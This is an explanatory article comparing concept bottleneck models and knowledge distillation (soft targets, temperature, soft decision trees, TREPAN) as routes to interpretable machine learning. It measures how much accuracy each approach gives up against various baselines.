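# Knowledge distillation and concept bottleneck models as interpretable alternatives, and what they cost in accuracy

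## Interpretable models and how their accuracy cost is measured

An interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose structure lets people follow its decisions, such as a short decision tree, a sum of a few curves, or a list of properties that a person can check. Deep neural networks are not interpretable, because their outputs depend on millions of learned numbers with no individual meaning. Two methods are meant to combine the accuracy of these networks with decisions that people can follow. Knowledge distillation trains a readable model to reproduce the outputs of an opaque one. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named properties of its input, called concepts, and computes its answer from those concepts alone. Both methods usually lose some accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much and whether the loss is necessary.

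In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers to sort bird photographs into 200 species. They used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs that has since become the standard test for concept bottleneck models. One classifier predicts the species directly from the pixels and is right 82.5% of the time. The other first scores 112 attributes, such as wing color and beak shape, then picks the species from those scores alone, and is right 80.1% of the time.

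A birder who uses the direct classifier gets a species and a score. If the answer looks wrong, the birder can't inspect any step between the photograph and the name, and can only accept the answer or overrule it. The bottleneck version also outputs its attribute scores, which a single linear layer turns into a species. The birder can see that the model scored the wing as black, change that entry to brown, and check whether the species changes. This correction is called an intervention. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, adds that they help with debugging, because the user can find out whether a wrong answer came from a misread attribute or from a bad rule for combining attributes.

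The step from pixels to "black wing" is hidden in both the bottleneck model and the direct classifier. In the bottleneck model, a deep network as opaque as the direct classifier performs this step, but the user can see the last stage of the decision.

### A model that explains itself, and an explanation added afterwards

An unconstrained model, or black box, is trained only for accuracy, with no requirement that people can understand how it makes predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one constrained in its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. For example, the model might use only a few inputs, or its predicted risk might be allowed only to rise as a certain input rises. Rudin doubts that one definition can serve every field. She also uses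 "black box" for models that are simple but secret, a sense not used below.

Another approach keeps the black box and builds a second model to explain it. Rudin first objects that if the explanation matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box, so a useful explanation must differ from it on some inputs. The explanation's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. At 90% fidelity, the explanation is wrong on one input in ten, and the user does not know which inputs those are.

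Two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a model that matches another's outputs may not explain how the other works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may use only those.

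Koh and colleagues trained linear probes, simple linear classifiers that run on a network's internal features, to recover the 112 bird attributes from the direct classifier. The probes got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not have allowed interventions, because nobody knows how to alter the network's internal activity to change only how it represents the wing.

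Defenders of added explanations can also cite measurements. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations back into predictors and scores them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box reached 0.917 and an interpretable sum of curves reached 0.900. A predictor rebuilt from the explanations of SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, reached 0.895. These figures suggest that a user could keep the black box's accuracy and still see nearly everything the interpretable model would have shown. But they measure how much the explanations convey on average. They don't show whether the explanation of a particular decision follows what the black box computed, which is what matters to a defendant.

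A distilled model can replace the original network or serve only to explain it. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree to imitate a network and then used the tree in the network's place. Used this way, the tree is an interpretable model, but it is less accurate than the network. If they had kept the network and used the tree only to understand it, they would have lost no accuracy, but the tree would have matched the network's behavior imperfectly.

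### Points lost and errors added

The accuracy cost is the unconstrained model's accuracy minus the interpretable model's accuracy on the same test data, in percentage points. For the birds, it is 82.5 − 80.1 = 2.4 points. Measured by error rate, the direct classifier is wrong on 17.5% of photographs and the bottleneck on 19.9%, so the bottleneck makes about 14% more errors (19.9 / 17.5 ≈ 1.14).

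The two measures can give very different results, as with Frosst and Hinton's models, which classify handwritten digits. The network was 99.21% accurate and the tree 96.76%, a drop of 2.45 points, almost the same as for the birds. But the tree's error rate was 3.24%, about four times the network's 0.79%.

The better measure depends on the purpose. In both cases the interpretable model makes 24 or 25 more errors per thousand inputs, and if all errors are equally hard to correct, that number matters when deciding whether to deploy it. The ratio matters more where people have built a process around the old error rate. An office with only enough staff to correct 79 misread forms in every 10,000 cannot correct 324. The ratio also better shows how much of the original model's skill has been lost, since a nearly perfect model becomes an ordinary one after losing only a few points. A reported loss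 of "a few percentage points" is therefore hard to interpret without the original model's accuracy.

Both measures are also net figures. On the 5,794 photographs of the bird test set, 2.4 points is about 139 images. The bottleneck might misclassify 139 images that the direct classifier gets right and gain none in return, or it might misclassify 400 of them and correctly classify 261 that the direct classifier gets wrong. Accuracy would be 2.4 points lower either way, but in the second case switching models would change whether the answer is right on more than a tenth of the photographs.

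### What the interpretable model is compared with

Researchers measure the accuracy cost by subtracting the interpretable model's accuracy from a baseline model's, but they choose different baselines. The table below compares the bottleneck's 80.1% accuracy with different baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Cost in points | Bottleneck's errors, as a multiple of the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
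| Same network, trained on species only | 82.5% | 2.4 | 1.14 |
| Same, without the narrow 112-unit layer | 82.7% | 2.6 | 1.15 |
| Network trained on species and attributes, free to use other features | 83.8% | 3.7 | 1.23 |
| A leading image-only model of 2026 | 92.8% | 12.7 | 2.8 |

The first three baselines come from Koh and colleagues, who use the 82.5% model as the standard of comparison. This comparison isolates the effect of the architecture, but the bottleneck model was trained on attribute annotations and the 82.5% model was not. The network in the third row was trained on the same annotations, but its predictions did not have to pass through them, so it is arguably the fairer comparison. Measured against that network, the bottleneck model's accuracy loss is about 50% larger.

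The last row uses a result from *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026). Most of the 12.7-point gap comes from the 2026 model's newer architecture and larger input images, not from interpretability. Comparisons across years can just as easily understate the cost of interpretability. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports a concept bottleneck that reaches 86.73% on the same birds, which is 4.2 points above the unconstrained model of 2020 but 6.1 points below the unconstrained model of 2026. Still, for a hospital or a court choosing a model today, the relevant baseline is the best model available.

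Many recent concept bottleneck models freeze a large pretrained network and train only a concept layer and a classifier on top. The natural baseline is a linear probe on the same frozen features, because it differs from the bottleneck only in skipping the concepts. On a 100-category set of everyday photographs, Tapli and colleagues found an accuracy of 91.30% for the probe and 82.27% for a plain bottleneck, a loss of 9 points and about twice as many errors. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead compares its bottleneck with a black-box classifier on the frozen features, which can be a small neural network and so can pick up patterns that a linear probe misses. Baselines built on frozen features can't show whether retraining the whole network would have raised accuracy further.

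The models being compared should also be the same size. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) creates its black box by taking a concept model with 500 additional unnamed units and switching off the part of training that ties units to concepts. The black box and the concept model then have the same capacity, so size cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

A measured loss in accuracy can become a gain when the baseline is itself constrained. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built bottlenecks whose concepts came from a language model instead of human annotators. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their bottleneck scored 86.40%, 2.4 points below the ordinary network's 88.80%. They also tested the ordinary network with a sparse last layer, in which each category can draw on only 25 to 35 features.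 That version scored 82.96%, 3.4 points below the bottleneck. Oikarinen and colleagues concluded from the sparse comparison that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy, but the comparison supports only the narrower claim that naming the features of an already sparse model need not reduce its accuracy further. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) lists both baselines, 70.10% and 58.34% on the 100-category version of the same photographs, and still counts beating the lower one as a success.

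Rudin objects to comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate. The choice of interpretable model affects the measured loss even within one study. In the bird model that reached 80.1% accuracy, training on species could also change the attribute scores. Koh and colleagues trained two stricter versions that learned the attribute scores from attribute labels alone. These reached 76.0% and 75.7%, losses of 6.5 and 6.8 points.

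The accuracy lost with a concept bottleneck also depends on the underlying network. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies one method to four pretrained networks and measures the loss for each on the birds. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 2.1, 4.5 and 5.9 points, so a single figure for the loss applies only to a particular pair of models.

### How much of a gap could be chance

A model's score would differ slightly on another sample of test photographs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual bird test set has 5,794 images, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). At 80% accuracy, the standard error is therefore √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,794) ≈ 0.0053, or about half a percentage point, and a 95% interval extends about one point either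 way.

Both bird classifiers were tested on the same photographs, and a blurred bird is hard for both, so their results are correlated. If the photographs had been different, the squared errors would add, giving the 2.4-point gap an error of about 0.7 points and an interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.8 points. Miller's formula for paired comparisons subtracts the shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5, the error would fall to about 0.5 points and the interval would narrow to between 1.4 and 3.4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a similar rule of thumb, based on a very large number of paired comparisons, that the error of a difference is about the same as the error of one score. The rule is only a rough guide for bird classifiers because Wang's data come from language models.

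The 2.4-point gap is therefore probably real, while a half-point gap on this test set could easily be due to chance. Published error bars are often not enough to tell whether a gap is real. Koh and colleagues report an error rate of 19.9% plus or minus 0.6 points for their bottleneck model, but that range reflects repeated training runs from different random starting points, all scored on the same photographs. As Wang points out, variation between runs does not account for chance in which test items were drawn.

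### Four views of the cost

Koh and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small. Their bottleneck came within a few points of the direct classifier on birds and did slightly better on knee x-rays, and it lets users inspect and correct the concepts. Others attribute the gap to flawed training. Tapli and colleagues reduced their bottleneck's deficit from 9 points to just under 6 by training it to imitate the linear probe.

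Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least where the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as age or number of past arrests. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) extends the claim, finding no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though it does report one between accuracy and extreme simplicity.

The last view is that the small figure is misleading. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the human attribute annotations for each bird photograph, without the image. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. This is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and a model given the image may pick up finer detail than a yes-or-no label records. But it is less than half of 80.1%, and if much of the difference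 comes from information that the attribute names do not express, the 2.4 points do not measure the accuracy lost by deciding by attributes.

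## Distillation into a smaller network

Researchers first used distillation to make accurate models smaller and faster. The most accurate model for a task is often an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models by averaging or voting. An ensemble of 100 models needs roughly 100 times the storage and computing time of one. In "Model Compression" (2006), Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large ensemble, the teacher.

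### Copying an ensemble on artificial inputs

The student trains on a large pool of inputs and the teacher's output for each. The inputs need no human labels, because the teacher supplies them, but they should resemble the inputs that the student will meet in use. Buciluă and his coauthors made such a pool from the training set with a procedure they called MUNGE. *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a blog post with code for numerical data, sets out the steps:

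1. Rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, and make a copy of the training set.
2. Take one example from the copy and find its nearest neighbor, the example whose attributes differ least from its own.
3. Go through the attributes one at a time. With a fixed probability, exchange the two examples' values and add noise. If the values are a and b, the example gets a random draw from a normal distribution centered on b, and the neighbor gets one centered on a. Both distributions have standard deviation |a − b|/s, where s is a setting.
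4. Do the same for every other example, then add the altered copy to the pool.
5. Start again from a fresh copy until the pool is large enough.

Suppose two patients have rescaled blood pressures of 0.30 and 0.40, and s is 2. The first patient's new value is typically within 0.05 of 0.40, and the second's is typically within 0.05 of 0.30. The patients were already alike, so the altered records stay plausible.

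Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2021) write in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination* that, on eight two-class problems, the student performed about as well as the ensemble while being "1000 times smaller and 1000 times faster". It also clearly beat the ensemble's best single model. Ba and Caruana, looking back in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), wrote slightly more cautiously that the small networks were "often" just as accurate.

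In *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020) retested MUNGE on 30 datasets. Their teachers were ensembles that often contained more than 100 models, and each student was the best of four standard types of single model. On two-class problems, average accuracy was 84.40% for the teachers, 83.72% for the MUNGE students and 82.85% for single models trained in the ordinary way. On problems with more than two classes, the averages were 83.84%, 82.80% and 80.80%. MUNGE therefore reduced the accuracy lost by replacing an ensemble with a single model from 1.6 to 0.7 points on two-class problems, though that improvement could be due to chance, and from 3.0 to 1.0 points on problems with more classes.

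Training the student on artificial inputs reduces one of the two errors that a small dataset causes. Fakoor and colleagues explain that the teacher already has errors from learning on a limited sample, and a student that copies it on the same sample adds its own. This second error shrinks roughly as 1/√m when the student is trained on m inputs, so adding artificial inputs helps until their lack of realism does more harm than good.

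In *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) enlarged an image dataset using a network that generates realistic pictures. The extra pictures improved students that copied a teacher, but they made the same small network worse when it trained on class labels. A generated picture of a cat may not look much like a cat, which makes "cat" a bad label. The teacher's output for that picture is still the right target for a student because the student's goal is to copy the teacher.

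Distillation still works better when the training inputs resemble real data. Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, compressed an ensemble of 30 networks that classify handwritten digits. A student trained to copy the ensemble on real digit images reached 97.46% accuracy, while one trained on random noise reached only 91.98%. With just a tenth of the real images, accuracy fell to 94.63%, but artificial digits from a generator trained on that same tenth raised it to 96.64%.

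### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and changed how the student uses the teacher's outputs. A classifier computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class i. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probabilities out. Suppose the teacher sees a handwritten 2 that looks a little like a 3 and nothing like a 7:

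| Class | Teacher's raw score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 | Ordinary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.9933 | 0.665 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.245 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.090 | 0 |

3 and 7 are equally wrong under the ordinary label. At T = 1 the teacher gives them different probabilities, but both are so close to zero that they barely affect training. At T = 5 the difference is large enough for the student to learn from. Hinton and colleagues call the teacher's probabilities soft targets.

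The student trains on a weighted average of two penalties. Write H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ for the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the probabilities b match the targets a. The loss is then

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

where p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the correct label, and q′ is the student's probabilities at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the correct label than on the soft targets. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

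The factor T² keeps the two penalties in balance. Training changes each of the student's scores in proportion to the gradient of the loss. If the teacher's scores are vᵢ, the gradient of the first penalty, before the factor T², is

∂H/∂zᵢ = (1/T)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

At a high temperature zᵢ/T is small, so exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. Suppose there are N classes and both models' scores average zero. The denominator of each softmax is then about N, and the gradient becomes

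∂H/∂zᵢ ≈ (1/T) · [(1 + zᵢ/T)/N − (1 + vᵢ/T)/N] = (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²)

Without the correction, raising T from 5 to 10 would make the soft targets count for about a quarter as much. Multiplying by T² cancels this effect. The last expression is, up to a constant, the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², so at high temperature the student learns to match the teacher's raw scores. Caruana and his collaborators had already trained students this way, so their method is a special case of distillation.

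If a student in the example above gives 2, 3 and 7 scores of 10, 0 and 5, it has 3 and 7 the wrong way round. It still predicts "2" with 99.3% confidence, so the ordinary label provides almost no correction. With the T² factor, the soft targets push its score for 3 upward with a strength of 0.007 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 5, approaching 5/3 (about 1.67) at very high temperature.

The temperature can be too high, especially for a small student. A high temperature makes the student copy even the teacher's lowest scores, which may be mostly noise because they had almost no effect on the teacher's own training. Hinton and colleagues found that students with at least 300 units in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4, perhaps because they had no capacity to spare for the lowest scores.

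### How much accuracy the small students lost

Hinton and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. They trained a teacher with two layers of 1,200 units, using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and digits shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 test errors. A smaller network with two layers of 800 units, trained without dropout or shifted digits, made 146. The same network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at T = 20. The drop from 146 to 74 is too large to be chance, though the remaining gap between student and teacher could be. However, 146 errors is a weak baseline, because dropout or shifted digits might have removed some of them without a teacher.

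The second test used a speech recognizer that assigned each 10-millisecond step of sound to one of 14,000 categories. A single network classified 58.9% of steps correctly, an ensemble of ten 61.1%, and one network distilled from the ensemble 60.8%. The full system got 10.9% of words wrong with the single network and 10.7% with either the ensemble or the distilled network. Distillation thus kept most of the ensemble's small advantage while needing a tenth of the computation to run.

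The table below compares these results with those of Papamakarios and of Liu and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10 images. All the distilled students in the table were trained only on real data.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student on ordinary labels | Distilled student | Points lost to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, layers of 800 and 800 units (Hinton and colleagues) | 99.33% | 98.54% | 99.26% | 0.07 |
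| Digits, layers of 50 and 30 units (Papamakarios) | 98.67% | 97.14% | 97.46% | 1.21 |
| Speech, one network for ten (Hinton and colleagues) | 61.1% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 0.3 |
| Pictures, 18-layer network (Liu and colleagues) | 95.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 1.5 |
| Pictures, LeNet, a small early network (Liu and colleagues) | 78.1% | 66.2% | 71.0% | 7.1 |
| Pictures, 5-layer network (Liu and colleagues) | 94.2% | 78.8% | 84.4% | 9.8 |

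The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly ten points, so Hinton's well-known digit result is close to a best case. Adding generated pictures to the training data reduced the three losses on pictures to 0.8, 2.8 and 7.6 points, but the five-layer network still made more than twice as many errors as its teacher.

### Why soft targets help

One explanation is that soft targets contain information about which wrong answers are nearly right. Hinton and colleagues tested this by removing every 3 from the student's training images, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to 3 on images of other digits. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because it had learned that 3 was a very unlikely answer. After the researchers raised its score for 3 by a constant, it misread only 14. This figure is somewhat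 optimistic because they chose the constant that gave the best test results, but adjusting one constant can't give a network the ability to recognize a 3, so the student must have learned that from the soft targets.

Fakoor and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training students on the same MUNGE inputs, labeled either with the teacher's probabilities or only with its top answer. On problems with more than two classes, students trained on the probabilities reached 82.80% accuracy, compared with 81.04% for those trained on the top answers. On two-class problems, where there is only one wrong answer, the difference was 0.15 percentage points.

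Soft targets also reduce noise in the labels. Suppose six people in ten would read a scrawled digit as a 7 and four would read it as a 1. An ordinary label records one of those readings as certain, and a similar scrawl may have the other label. A good teacher gives both scrawls about 60% for 7 and 40% for 1, so the student doesn't have to average out the conflicting labels. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the speech network reached 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels for 3% of the training data. With soft targets for the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it reached with ordinary labels for the full set. But the teacher had trained on all the data, so its soft targets passed on some of what it had learned from the other 97%.

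Researchers still don't agree on which explanation matters most, and some results suggest that imitating the teacher well does not fully explain the benefits of distillation. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) found that fidelity was about the same across four teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-10, even though only some of the students gained accuracy. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that as students get wider, their agreement with the teacher grows much faster on its mistakes than on its correct answers.

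### When a student falls short of its teacher

The networks in Hinton's experiments are tiny by current standards, and recent work mostly studies language models. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens (pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, here the cross-entropy of its predictions on unseen text, and fitted a formula of this shape:

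student's loss ≈ teacher's loss + g · (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ

N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters in the bracket are fitted constants. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor g grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have learned on its own. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second, and beyond some point the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

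In this formula, the teacher's size matters only through the teacher's loss, while the student's size and training both matter. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that training the same student for longer can change which teacher is best.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that increasing the teacher's size helps only until it is about as large as the student. In every pair where the teacher was smaller, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) reports that a student with 1.7 billion parameters performed similarly whether its teacher had 4 billion or 14 billion.

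In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with the standard method did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When training gave less weight to steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the larger teacher produced the better student, so part of the capacity gap comes from the training method and can be fixed. Some of the gap may be harder to remove. In *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of large recommendation systems, small students still benefited from distillation but gained less of the teacher's advantage as the size difference grew.

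Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student gets enough data. Distillation reaches a given loss with less data, but it saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. With plentiful data, the remaining gap in loss between a small model and a large one comes from the small model's size, so changing the teacher won't remove it.

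### Smaller students are not easier to read

None of the neural-network students described above is interpretable. The 800-unit digit student has about 1.3 million weights, against 2.4 million in its teacher. Papamakarios's student has about 41,000, some 400 times fewer than the ensemble it copied, but it still passes each digit's 784 pixel values through 80 hidden units that have no named meaning. The distilled speech network has 85 million parameters, the same number as the ordinary network it improved on. These students lose accuracy because they are small, so their losses don't measure how much accuracy a model gives up to be interpretable.

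Fakoor and colleagues describe distilled models as less opaque than ensembles and easier to debug. This is true for an engineer, who maintains one model instead of a hundred. Distillation helps much less with explaining a single decision, because their student models were neural networks and large collections of trees, which Rudin would also call black boxes.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, make the same point about other ways to shrink a network, such as deleting weights or storing them less precisely. They also distinguish students limited by their size from those limited by their form. Their student is a network of true-or-false logic gates, which people can read as rules. On several datasets, such networks are less accurate than ordinary neural networks, and making them larger does not reliably make them as accurate.

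A student limited only by its size can usually regain accuracy if it is made larger, but this may not work for a student that has to be readable. On handwritten digits, Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree was 2.45 percentage points less accurate than its teacher, while the 800-unit network was 0.07 points less accurate than a similar teacher. The tree and the network differ in size as well as form, so the gap between these losses can't be attributed to readability alone.

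## The case for distilling into a model people can read

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a certain value. Each test leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds an answer. To see why a tree gave an answer, a person reads the tests on the path to its leaf, of which there are at most eight in a tree eight levels deep. A neural network has no such path to read, but it usually makes fewer mistakes than a tree on new data.

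Frosst and Hinton attribute this partly to a shortage of data in the lower parts of a tree. Every training example goes through the first test, but only some of them reach any given later test. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so in a tree with 256 leaves the average leaf receives about 234. Tests near the bottom are therefore fitted to few images and pick up accidental patterns in them.

A trained network can ease the shortage of training data by labeling extra inputs and supplying soft targets. Supporters of distillation conclude that a tree's low accuracy is partly a training problem, and that a good teacher network can pass some of its accuracy on to a tree that people can follow.

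Experiments on student neural networks support the first half of this argument. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. With a tenth of the training images, a network reached 35.4% accuracy when it learned from ordinary labels and 60.8% when it copied a teacher trained on the full set. With all the images, copying the teacher added only 2.1 percentage points. The lower tests in a decision tree always have little data to learn from, so a teacher ought to help them too.

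The idea predates the term "distillation". *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a tree by querying a network. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test in the tree. If too few training examples reach that point, it generates new ones that would reach it and labels them with the network's outputs. To choose which leaf to expand next, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. It therefore expands a leaf with 20% of inputs and 10% disagreement (0.020) before one with 5% of inputs and 30% disagreement (0.015).

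Craven and Shavlik limited TREPAN's trees to 15 tests. In predicting heart disease, the network was 84.5% accurate, TREPAN was 81.8% accurate, and two ordinary tree algorithms were 71.0% and 74.6% accurate. In recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN used an average of 10 tests, while one of the ordinary algorithms used 155 and was less accurate. On all four tasks, TREPAN was more accurate than both algorithms and between 1.4 and 3.0 points less accurate than the network.

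### The soft decision tree

TREPAN learned only from the network's chosen answer. Frosst and Hinton wanted a tree that could learn from soft targets by gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to all of their numbers at once. Yes-or-no tests don't allow such adjustments, so Frosst and Hinton used gradual tests instead.

Each inner node i of their tree has a filter wᵢ, which contains one weight for every input value, and a constant bᵢ. For an input x, the node calculates the probability of taking the right-hand branch:

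pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

A larger β pushes this probability closer to 0 or 1. The probability of reaching leaf l, Pˡ(x), is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the first node sends an image right with probability 0.9 and the next sends it left with probability 0.8, the probability of reaching the leaf at the end of that path is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Each leaf l applies a softmax to learned numbers to get a probability Qˡₖ for every class k. These numbers are fixed after training, so a leaf outputs the same probabilities for every input that reaches it, and only the nodes above it distinguish between inputs.

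The loss for one example is the cross-entropy between the target T and each leaf, weighted by the probability of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σₗ Pˡ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qˡₖ

The formula printed in the paper also takes the logarithm of the sum, which would be the logarithm of a negative number, so the version here follows the paper's description in words. When Frosst and Hinton distill, T mixes the correct label with the network's probabilities. Suppose a tree has two leaves, one giving the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If an image reaches the better leaf with probability 0.7, its loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76. Raising that probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to about 0.33. Training can therefore improve the tree either by changing what a leaf predicts or by making the image more likely to reach a better leaf.

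Early in training, a node may start sending nearly everything the same way. The curve σ is almost flat there, so the node gets almost no signal to change and half of the tree below it goes to waste. Frosst and Hinton add a penalty to prevent this. They calculate the average share of a node's inputs that goes right,

αᵢ = Σₓ Pⁱ(x) pᵢ(x) / Σₓ Pⁱ(x)

where Pⁱ(x) is the probability of reaching node i, and add

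C = −λ Σᵢ [½ log αᵢ + ½ log(1 − αᵢ)]

to the loss. Leaving out λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, a node that splits its inputs evenly adds 0.69, one that sends 90% the same way adds 1.20, and one that sends 99% adds 2.31. The strength halves with each level down the tree, because a node near the bottom may have only two classes left to separate, one of them much more common than the other.

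The tree uses only its most probable leaf for the final answer. Averaging the answers of all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to cover every filter in the tree. A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, compared with eight on the path to a single leaf.

On MNIST, a soft tree of depth 8 trained on the correct labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy. Distillation raised this to 96.76%, closing about half of the 4.76-point gap to the network, which reached 99.21%. On Connect4, where the task is to predict the winner of a board game from a position partway through, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. Frosst and Hinton do not report the network's accuracy on this task. On Letter, a set of numerical measurements of printed capital letters, the tree reached 78.0% alone and 81.0% after distillation, while an ensemble of networks reached 95.9%.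 Distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap, leaving about 15 points.

### How much of the gap distillation recovers

Each test in a soft tree weighs every input value, which is unusual for a decision tree. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018) used an ordinary tree, which tests one pixel at a time, and trained it to predict the network's raw scores for the ten digits. At a depth of ten levels, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 84.50% to 86.55%, compared with 99.25% for the network.

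Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, describe a semiconductor factory where the task was to predict from 5,104 measurements whether the amount of metal etched from a wafer would be too low, too high or within specification. A network was right 91.2% of the time, but the factory's engineer was more comfortable with decision trees. An ordinary tree reached 74.3%, and the best distilled tree 75.6%. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the network differently and reached 77.1%. They kept the original labels and gave a training example more weight when the network assigned a high probability to its correct label. That tree still made more than two and a half times as many errors as the network. They tried only one tree algorithm, so a better tree may be possible.

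The most recent large test is by Suh and Jha, who distilled networks into readable networks of logic gates on 20 datasets. They report gains of up to 15 points, but the largest gains come from trying four ways of distilling and picking the one with the best test score on each dataset. This favors distillation even if it does nothing, because any of the four attempts could score well by luck. Averaged over the 20 datasets, the logic networks scored 76.9% without distillation and between 76.4% and 77.9% when the same distillation method was used on every dataset. The teachers averaged 85.5%.

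The table shows how much of the original gap each method closed. For TREPAN, "without teacher" refers to the better of the two ordinary tree algorithms. For the logic networks, "distilled" refers to the best of the four methods on average.

| Student and task | Network | Readable model without teacher | Distilled | Share of gap recovered | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 73% | 2.7 |
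| Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 16% | 2.7 |
| Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% | 49% | 2.5 |
| Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, letters | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 17% | 14.9 |
| Liu, Wang and Matwin's ordinary tree, digits | 99.25% | 84.50% | 86.55% | 14% | 12.7 |
| Dhurandhar and colleagues' ordinary tree, factory | 91.2% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 8% | 15.6 |
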